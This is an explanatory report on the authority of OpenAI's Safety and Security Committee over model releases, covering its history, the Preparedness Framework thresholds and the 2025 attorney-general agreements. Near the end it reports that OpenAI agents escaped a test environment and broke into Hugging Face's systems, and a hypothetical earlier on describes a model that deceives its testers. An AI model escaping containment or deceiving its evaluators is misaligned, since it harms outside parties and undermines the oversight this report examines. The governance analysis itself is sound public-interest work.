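# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: its authority over model releases and its record

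## What is the committee, and where does it come in a release decision?

The Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security in the development and release of OpenAI's models. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The board created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024) and made it an independent oversight committee that September (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Since October 2025, agreements with two state attorneys general have also given it the power to require safety measures or halt a release.

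In OpenAI's published release procedure, staff test the model, an internal group recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and finally the committee oversees that decision.

### The nonprofit, the company and the two attorneys general

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware, with offices in San Francisco. The nonprofit still exists under the legal name OpenAI, Inc., and now calls itself the OpenAI Foundation. Like any charity, it has no owners, and its directors must use its assets for its stated mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity.

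A separate entity, OpenAI Group PBC, builds and sells the models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a declared public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It took this form in a restructuring in October 2025, and it has outside investors who expect a return.

The nonprofit controls the company through special shares called Class N stock, which give the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. This control doesn't depend on the size of the nonprofit's financial stake, so an investor can buy a large part of the company without gaining the right to appoint a director. But choosing directors is an imprecise way to influence a single model release, and the two boards have the same chair, Bret Taylor. The OpenAI Foundation noted his dual role in September 2026, when it announced that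 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was joining the nonprofit's board.

State officials have a role because of charity law. A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors squander its assets, so the state's attorney general acts for the public instead. Delaware's attorney general has this duty towards OpenAI because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and California's has it because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. Much of what the nonprofit owned in 2025 was its interest in the for-profit business, so a plan to reorganise that business would also rearrange charitable assets. Both offices examined the plan and obtained commitments before it went ahead. California's are in an agreement of 27 October 2025 (the California memorandum), and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection issued the next day (the Delaware statement).

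Some of those commitments concern safety, which charity regulators don't usually negotiate over. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that they cover decisions as specific as how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume work after an incident. This is an advocate's reading, but it does explain why a question about one model's release can reach an attorney general.

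### What the staff test, and against which thresholds

OpenAI decides on releases under a policy it first published in December 2023. Version 2 of that policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, describes how it makes those decisions. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI handles lesser harms, and political persuasion, under other policies.

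Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase a danger that already exists. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches Critical when its abilities create a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, this means it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human guidance.

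OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models High in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

The level determines when safeguards must be in place. OpenAI must have adequate security controls while developing a High model and adequate safeguards before releasing it. For a Critical model, the safeguards must already work during development, even if no release is planned. The framework's guideline for Critical models is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard.

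The first step in an ordinary release is to decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents for internal use if they substantially advance what AI can do, major changes in how people can use an existing model (such as letting outsiders fine-tune it), and minor updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the organisation, decides doubtful cases.

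Staff then run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, including practical work such as troubleshooting laboratory problems. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people keep finding better ways to use a finished model.

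### What the Safety Advisory Group recommends

The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, or that it has not and needs no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which may mean attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. The group's conclusion depends on both the scores and its judgment of how sound the tests were.

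This stage can move quickly, as it did with Astra. OpenAI gathered striking results over a few days in early August 2026, concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical ability, and said so publicly the next day. The firm designation followed more than three weeks later, after further tests.

If a model has crossed a threshold, the group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways this particular release could lead to severe harm and match each one to a safeguard. They also give evidence that the safeguards work and estimate the remaining risk. They have to consider both harm from malicious users and harm that a misaligned model causes by itself.

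The group weighs this report against the model's abilities and the risk that other developers' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or, if it finds the safeguards inadequate, propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The release decision depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI attaches no number to that phrase. An outside critique of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the new structure and the attention to misaligned models in internal use, but objects that the framework commits OpenAI to little because its sections on safeguards give no level of assurance. The objection seems to apply to any later review as well, since a committee checking a release decision has no fixed standard to hold it to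 and must largely repeat the judgement.

### Who decides, and what the committee can see

The Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to what the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. It may reject the group's advice or decide without the group, which under the framework has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair.

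The committee comes after leadership in a release decision, and the framework covers it in a few lines of an appendix on decision-making. The committee "will be given visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from leadership. The board may, where necessary, reverse a decision or order a different course. On this text, that power belongs to the board as a whole, not to the committee. The committee's own power to halt a release comes from the agreements of October 2025, which OpenAI made six months after it wrote version 2 of the framework.

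A release does not have to wait for the committee under this process. The committee does not routinely receive the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report, and leadership does not need its vote or signature. The framework also has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, in which the chair of the Safety Advisory Group coordinates with leadership, but it does not mention the committee there.

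The committee is fairly well placed to catch an executive who ignores a warning, but poorly placed to catch a mistake that everyone below it shares. Suppose the advisory group wants to delay a model and the chief executive overrules it. OpenAI undertakes to document the reports the group receives and the group's reasoning, so the committee will find the disagreement if it asks for the file. But suppose the tests underestimate what the model can do. The group finds that the model has crossed no threshold and recommends nothing further, and leadership releases it. Everyone has followed the process, and the file contains no dispute to attract anyone's attention.

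The committee's information also comes mainly from the people whose decisions it reviews, since leadership is the party it can require reports from. It could also learn from employees, who can report suspected violations of the framework under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns and request summaries of test results and recommendations. In November 2026 four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under a programme described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If their findings reach the committee, they could give it evidence that leadership did not select.

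Because the committee acts late in the release process, the quality of the earlier steps matters even more, and who now carries them out is disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

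On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal duties. It is the public safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires from large developers, and it also summarizes OpenAI's safety arrangements under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

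The new document covers more risks than the older policy. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the older policy set the threshold at thousands of deaths. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, though OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory. The document sorts abilities into three tiers, and in cybersecurity and biology the upper two follow the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so a model's rating under one document largely determines its rating under the other.

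OpenAI also has new reporting duties. It must document its risk assessment for each covered model, decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and check whether the law requires it to report an incident to the authorities. Two subsidiaries, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union, are responsible for compliance. The Irish subsidiary's board oversees the models' risks for European purposes.

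The document mentions the committee once, where it says OpenAI will present material updates of the framework to the committee and the Irish board "for oversight". This gives the committee a role in changes to the rules, but the text doesn't mention approval. The passage also places the committee under the board of the OpenAI Foundation rather than the company's board, a point that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework leaves vague. For decisions about particular releases, the document refers to the older policy's appendix, so the committee's place in the process is unchanged.

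### Whether OpenAI has revised the route since August 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models, and it wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any model reached that level. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 without having made that update. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, and OpenAI described the safeguards for Critical abilities in the announcement itself.

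OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that the rewriting had begun. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 of the framework by early December 2026. An internal draft may exist and may treat the committee differently.

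On 18 November, OpenAI published a description of its current practice, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A model now passes through three stages. Researchers first train and test it in isolation. Employees then use it for real work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage.

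This means a decision matters earlier, because a model with access to the company's own systems can do damage months before anyone proposes to sell it. As before, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the committee oversees them.

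## How did an advisory panel gain a say over releases, and why did the chief executive leave it?

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 as a purely advisory body. Less than four months later, OpenAI announced that the committee would also have authority to delay a release and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer a member.

The full board already had this power. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It created the Safety Advisory Group to prepare executives and directors for safety decisions. Leadership would decide on releases, but the board kept a "right to reverse decisions", as Thorbecke reported for CNN. The directors could therefore hold back a model that executives considered safe, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of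 New AI Releases* (2023).

That policy came out a month after the board fired Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with directors. Employees and investors revolted, he was soon chief executive again, and three directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever) resigned from the board, as TIME recounts. OpenAI returned Altman to the board in March 2024, after an outside investigation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone*. From then on he both ran the company and sat on the board that could overrule its management.

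### The committee of May 2024

The committee followed a bad month for OpenAI's safety staff. Sutskever, who was still chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control if it surpassed human intelligence. Both resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after setting it up. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, until "we finally reached a breaking point". OpenAI was also criticised that month for exit agreements under which departing employees would lose their vested shares if they disparaged the company. It later said that it had never enforced those terms and would remove them.

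On 28 May OpenAI announced the new committee and, in the same post, said it had begun training its next frontier model. The directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman would lead the committee. (Taylor chaired the board, so when OpenAI marked him as "Chair" it could have meant of the board or of the committee.) Five employees would join them: Jakub Pachocki, the new chief scientist, and the heads of security (Matt Knight), alignment science (John Schulman), safety systems (Lilian Weng) and preparedness (Aleksander Madry).

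OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official.

Six of the nine members, including Altman, worked for the company, and some of them ran the work the committee was to examine. Madry's team, for instance, tested models for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024), an Associated Press story carried by PBS NewsHour, described the committee as "filled with company insiders". SiliconANGLE (2024) cited observers who thought such a panel might provide little or no independent oversight. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman's role could draw scrutiny, given what Leike had just said about the leadership.

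Altman's membership was a problem because, under the December 2023 policy, he and his executives decided whether to release a model. As a committee member he would then help advise the board on such decisions, and as a director he would vote on that advice.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, however, told Bajwa and Sriram of Reuters that the arrangement should "help streamline product development while maintaining accountability". Employees also know the tests and the systems better than any outside director. That is a good reason to include them on a panel that drafts procedures, but a much weaker reason to include them on one that checks executives' decisions. The May mandate was broad enough to cover both jobs.

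The board added two directors to the committee during the review. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, joined on 13 June. When it announced his appointment, OpenAI (2024) again described the committee's job as making recommendations to the full board. Zico Kolter joined on 8 August, and OpenAI (2024) listed Altman and Taylor among his fellow members. Kolter was the only AI researcher on the board, according to The Bradford Era (2024), which suggested that his arrival should offset the criticism that the committee was mostly staff. The same week, with less than three weeks of the review to go, the committee lost its head of alignment science when Schulman left for Anthropic, a rival developer that Leike had already joined.

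### What the 90-day review recommended

The 90 days ended on 26 August. The full board then considered the recommendations, and on 16 September OpenAI published the ones it was adopting in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). They fall into five areas.

1. **Independent governance.** The committee becomes an "independent Board oversight committee" under Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members.
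2. **Security.** OpenAI would divide up internal information more strictly and hire more people for its round-the-clock security teams. It was also considering a centre through which AI companies could share intelligence about threats.
3. **Transparency.** OpenAI would look for more ways to explain its safety work, and pointed to the system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) that it already published.
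4. **Outside collaboration.** It would seek more independent testing. It mentioned work with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the safe use of AI in biology labs, and recent agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes.
5. **A single safety framework.** OpenAI would set "clearly defined success criteria" for launches, in a framework that the committee would approve.

Much of this described things OpenAI was already doing or might do. Of the first four areas, only the first gave the committee a new role in releases. The fifth could have mattered as much, because a committee that approves launch criteria influences every release without having to intervene.

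The later documents only partly support that. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the closest public match for the promised criteria, sets no fixed standard for safeguards and gives the committee only oversight of leadership's decisions. Updates to the May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework also go to the committee "for oversight", a weaker term than the "approved" used in September 2024.

### The two mandates side by side

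In September, OpenAI announced changes to nearly every part of the committee's job that it had specified in May, and defined several parts it had left open.

| | 28 May 2024 | 16 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Make recommendations to the full board | Oversee safety and security as an independent committee of the board |
| Subject | "Critical safety and security decisions" for OpenAI's projects and operations | The processes guiding model development and deployment, "among other things" |
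| Information | Nothing specified | Briefings from leadership on safety evaluations for major releases; regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release; regular contact with safety and security staff |
| Power over a release | None stated | Authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release |
| Safety rules | Evaluate and develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards within 90 days | Approve the new safety and security framework |
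| Members | Four directors and five employees | Four directors, no employees |

The entry on information may be the most useful in practice. In May OpenAI had not said what the committee would see after its review. In September it promised briefings on the evaluations, and regular reports after that. This is more concrete than the "visibility into processes" in the April 2025 framework. But company leadership gives the briefings, and the promised contact with safety staff is the only part of the arrangement that could give members a different account.

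The power to delay is less clear, because of the words "along with the full board". They could mean that the committee and the board each have the authority, so that four directors could stop a launch by themselves. They could also mean that the two must act together, so the committee would need the board's agreement. On the second reading, the committee gained less than the headlines suggested, since the board could already overrule management under the 2023 policy. The committee would have gained better information and a formal part in the decision, but no veto.

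Most coverage left the phrase out. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, for example, credited only the committee with the power to delay releases. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* added that the committee would have 90 days to act on a concern. OpenAI set no deadline in its post, and heise online apparently mistook the length of the summer's review for one.

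Kolter described the committee's power cautiously, telling the Associated Press a year later that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). A request can be refused, though Kolter was speaking in an interview and may not have chosen the word with legal precision. The formal terms are in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement.

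The committee may delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed", but OpenAI also did not say in its post who decides when they have been. If executives may decide this, a delay could be short. OpenAI gave one example of the committee's work, its review of the safety results for the o1 model, and did not suggest that this had delayed anything.

### Why Altman left

OpenAI gave no reason for Altman's departure. Its September post names the four members but doesn't mention Altman or Taylor, so it doesn't indicate whether Altman asked to go or the other directors wanted him out. News outlets described his exit differently. TIME described him as "stepping down", while *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) referred to his "removal".

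The usual explanation for Altman's departure is that he had a conflict of interest. Morris wrote that the change was "seemingly" meant to address such concerns, and Engadget wrote that it "appears to be" an attempt to do so. TIME more firmly presented his exit as a consequence of the first recommendation, on independent governance, since he ran the company's business operations. Business Insider described the new line-up as a relief to critics who had doubted that a watchdog could work with the chief executive on it. None of these accounts quotes anyone at OpenAI giving that reason. A year later, O'Brien similarly described Altman's departure from the committee as "a move seen as giving it more independence". His quotations from Kolter concern the committee's powers and the risks it considers, not Altman's departure.

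Still, the inference is a good one, because OpenAI announced the new membership under the heading of independent governance and every employee left the committee at the same time. If Altman had left because he was too busy, that would not explain why the head of security and the chief scientist left too. Taylor's departure is harder to explain this way, because he was not an executive. Perhaps the directors wanted some distance between the committee and the chair of the board it reports to, but that is a guess.

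The membership lists also show that the board made the committee independent by removing members and recruited nobody new. All four members of the new committee had belonged to the old one by 8 August. Altman was still a member on that date, 72 days into the review, so he spent most of the review on the committee that went on to recommend independent governance. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement whether he argued for the recommendation, accepted it or opposed it.

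### What his departure changed

After Altman left the committee that examined the company's safety decisions, its members could discuss his judgement without him there as a fellow member. He still led the management that made those decisions, and he remained a director. If the committee needed the full board's support to delay a model, he would be one of the people it had to persuade.

But losing the employees left the committee with no members who worked on the models every day, and Kolter was the only machine-learning researcher still on it. The others had run a technology company, a military command and a corporate legal department. They would depend on him and the company's staff to tell them whether a test result meant what the executives claimed.

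The committee was still not independent of the board. All its members were OpenAI directors, which is presumably why heise online called it an "(almost) independent" body. Even a fully independent board would not be enough for Toner and McCauley, who had left the board after the failed attempt to remove Altman. They had argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI's directors could not resist the profit motive alone, and that without outside oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable". Commercial pressure was growing while the committee was being restructured. Earlier in September, as TIME noted, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of up to $150 billion, and that the deal might depend on changing its corporate structure.

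## What may the committee do to a release, and who can enforce it?

The committee has the formal power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that has passed every test in the company's safety policy. OpenAI accepted this in October 2025, in its terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California text omits the words "along with the full board", which made the 2024 description of the power unclear. But OpenAI has not published the two documents that would explain how the power works in practice, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI could go to court to enforce it.

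### What OpenAI agreed to

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's office (2025) has 28 numbered paragraphs, three of which determine what the committee can do to a release.

Under paragraph 8, the company's certificate of incorporation must require its board to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues" and to ignore what shareholders stand to gain or lose. The same rule applies when the board responds to any decision the committee's members make in that role.

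Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the nonprofit and confirms the powers that the nonprofit's board gave it on 15 September 2024 by unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting. The company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

Paragraph 11 lets the committee require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee therefore doesn't have to show that a model has reached the High threshold or that OpenAI has broken its own rules. "Require" is firmer than "request", the word Kolter used in his Associated Press interview.

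OpenAI did not present these powers as new. Under paragraph 11, the committee "has and will continue to have" its authority, and under paragraph 9, the approval right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring. OpenAI's *Our structure* also describes the committee as continuing "its current role". Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

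If he is right, the main change in October 2025 was that outsiders gained some influence over the committee's powers. Before then, the nonprofit's board could probably have withdrawn those powers with another private resolution. Now it must notify California's attorney general first.

The mission-only rule in paragraph 8 excludes money as a reason for releasing a model, but neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety (Claims Journal, 2026). A director could still argue in good faith that a quick release benefits humanity, perhaps because it gets a medical tool to patients sooner or keeps customers away from a less careful rival.

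Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reads the mission more broadly. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office described it as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. The company must also carry out the mission according to the OpenAI Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) noted that long-term safety is one of the Charter's principles. A director who disregarded safety altogether would therefore have trouble arguing that doing so served the mission.

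### How Delaware's terms compare

Not For Private Gain matched the two states' terms paragraph by paragraph. The committee has nearly the same position in both.

| Subject | California memorandum | Delaware statement |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts | Paragraph 8, which binds the company's "Board" | Paragraph 6, in almost the same words, which binds its "directors" |
| Committee's place and approval right | Paragraph 9, with a copy of the contract for the attorney general | Paragraph 7; Delaware's announcement does not mention the contract |
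| Power to halt a release | Paragraph 11 | Paragraph 9, with the same power to go beyond the thresholds |
| Warning of changes | Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | Advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", as the announcement puts it |

The Delaware Department of Justice also called the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security. That description is hard to reconcile with a committee that only reviews executives' decisions, so it may support a broad reading of the committee's powers. California's text has no equivalent description.

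### A model that passes its tests

Suppose a new model scores below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group asks for nothing further, the chief executive approves the release, and staff prepare to launch the model the following week. But the committee objects because it has learned that the model sometimes deceives its testers, which none of the three thresholds covers.

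Under paragraph 11, the committee could require another month of testing and forbid a launch until the results are in. It would not have to meet any standard of proof or give reasons, though a written explanation would help if the dispute reached a judge. The paragraph also does not limit how long a halt may last.

OpenAI agreed in paragraph 11 that the committee could act on a model below every threshold, so the company would have a weak argument if it replied that such a model raises no safety issue and leaves the committee nothing to approve. That argument also conflicts with Not For Private Gain, which reads "safety and security issues" in paragraph 8 as including every decision the committee's members make in that role. If that reading is correct, the committee's objection is enough to bring the release under the mission-only rule.

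Executives could also ask the company's board for support. The directors would have to disregard lost sales, a promise to a large customer, and the effect on the next funding round, but they could still conclude that a month's delay would do humanity more harm than good. The committee could answer that its approval right would have little force if the board could override it because the directors saw the mission differently.

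If the chief executive launched the model without consulting the company's board, paragraph 8 would help less because it governs how directors reason. The committee would have to rely on its approval right under the contract between the company and the nonprofit. A board committee has no legal existence of its own, so the nonprofit would have to bring any claim, and its board would normally decide whether to do so.

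The nonprofit's board has a stronger power through its Class N stock, which lets it remove the company's directors. But after Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also served on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. Those nine would be deciding whether to sue a company they help run, or whether to remove themselves from its board.

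The nonprofit's board might also side with the company. Neither the California memorandum nor the Preparedness Framework has a procedure for overruling the committee, though the framework lets the board reverse decisions by company leadership. But boards can usually change the committees they create, and this one could rewrite the 2024 consent or transfer the work to a "successor committee", a possibility mentioned in paragraph 8.

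If the change were material, the nonprofit would have to notify California's attorney general beforehand. Paragraph 11 sets no minimum notice period and gives the attorney general no veto. The attorney general could still argue that OpenAI promised the committee would "continue to have" its authority, and that giving notice does not entitle the board to break that promise.

### What the published terms leave open

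The California text suggests that the committee can halt a release alone, because paragraph 11 gives the power to the committee and doesn't mention the board. It is also later and more formal than the 2024 announcement, which gave the power to the committee "along with the full board". But paragraph 9 refers back to the written consent. If the consent requires the board's agreement before a halt, OpenAI could argue that the committee only kept a power it shared with the board. The number of committee votes needed for a halt is also unknown.

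The effect of the committee's silence is less clear. An approval right normally means that the company needs approval before it can launch, so silence would delay the release. But OpenAI agreed to an "effective" approval right that matches its earlier practice, and under its published procedure, leadership made the decision and the committee could review it. On that reading, OpenAI can release a model unless the committee vetoes it in time.

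Some evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the committee's review is stricter in practice than OpenAI's published procedure indicates. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the committee's requests for data "prior to final review" had delayed some models. If those models were waiting for the committee to finish, it has something closer to a real approval step. But he may have been describing a custom that the company is free to drop.

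Neither OpenAI nor California defined "safety and security" in the memorandum. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy observed in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the company's articles of incorporation don't define the term either. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, unions and philanthropic groups that has campaigned over the restructuring. The best clue to the term's meaning is in paragraph 9, where the approval right covers safety and security "as described above", which refers to processes and practices in "model development and deployment".

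Training is within the committee's remit because it is the main part of developing a model. It is less certain whether the committee can stop a training run. Paragraph 11 gives it power over mitigation measures "up to and including" halting a release. Pausing training could count as one of these measures, or it could be more drastic than halting a release and so fall outside that power. The approval right may be the better basis for stopping a run, but the contract that sets its limits is unpublished.

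Employees' use of a model before its public release probably counts as "deployment", but it would be odd to call it a "release". So the committee could probably require safeguards for such use, but its authority to forbid it is less clear. It is also unclear whether the power to halt a release includes withdrawing a model that customers already have.

The committee's authority is least clear over military contracts. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the contract. Running a model on military systems is a deployment, and the technical limits on it look like a safety practice. Choosing the customer or which missions to support looks more like business or public policy. The committee might therefore have authority over the safeguards in such a contract but not over the decision to sign it.

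Paragraph 12 raises a similar doubt about consumer products. OpenAI commits there to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, but the paragraph doesn't mention the committee. That work may be outside the committee's remit, or the attorney general may just have wanted a separate promise about it.

The committee oversees only OpenAI and the affiliates that OpenAI controls. If it halts a release, the halt may not bind Microsoft, an investor with its own rights to OpenAI's intellectual property.

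The consent and the contract could settle many of these questions. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the consent. It asked again in September 2026, and also asked for the contract's wording on safety and security, noting that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contractual right, "including whether it remains in place". As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed either document in a press release or stock-offering filing. California's attorney general should have a copy of the contract, because paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to supply it promptly, along with any material amendments.

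### Who can go to court

California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum directly. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both parties accepted in advance. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, but a future attorney general could agree to end it, and the memorandum does not require court approval.

Both attorneys general also have their older powers over charities. According to Not For Private Gain, they could intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. This would cover a committee that never objected to anything. But an attorney general would need evidence of why the members stayed silent, and the California memorandum doesn't require them to record their reasons. Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general demand such records, written at the time of each major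 decision.

California gets some information through regular meetings. Senior people from the company must be available to meet every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. Members of the Safety and Security Committee have no such duty, although they could answer questions if asked. OpenAI must provide "timely information" about its operations, but paragraph 18, which covers the meetings, does not specifically require it to report a halted release or an objection that executives ignored.

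Jennings seems to expect more than this. In Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, she said she expected the safety expert on the board to report any problems immediately. The California memorandum contains no such duty. According to the same report, OpenAI is adding two independent members to the committee, but her office's announcement instead describes a requirement that two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board.

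An attorney general would probably have to ask a court for an emergency order, because a launch can be days away and an ordinary lawsuit takes months. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control, so it could not use this power in a dispute over a model's safety.

Under paragraph 23, the memorandum's terms apply only to its parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit. Employees who think the committee missed a danger cannot sue under it, nor can customers, campaign groups or people harmed by a model, though some of them may have claims under other laws. Kolter could not sue under it in his own name either. The company is not a separate party, so its duties to the committee depend on its own charter and its contract with the nonprofit.

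### Whether the attorneys general would act

Critics doubted from the start that these arrangements would restrain the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. But Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that he thought the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role", though much would depend on its members and their relationship to OpenAI.

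Not For Private Gain called the committee's approval rights the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan, under which the nonprofit would have had no such oversight. But it considered them a large step down from the earlier structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the business at management level. It also warned that the committee might be tempted to favour speed by a warrant that gives the nonprofit more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

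The attorneys general replied that they would keep watching. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit."

California Attorney General Bonta has since sued OpenAI, in mid-November 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent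 hack* (2026) reported his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in.

The lawsuit is strong evidence that California is willing to confront OpenAI, but weaker evidence that it would enforce the committee's powers. The central allegation in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court could rule on that allegation without deciding whether the committee can stop a launch by itself or what its approval right covers.

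Not For Private Gain connected the break-in with the October 2025 terms in its September 2026 review. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because the incident cast doubt on whether the company was giving safety enough priority. It rated the approval right only "presumed compliant"; outsiders cannot read the contract.

### What a stock offering could change

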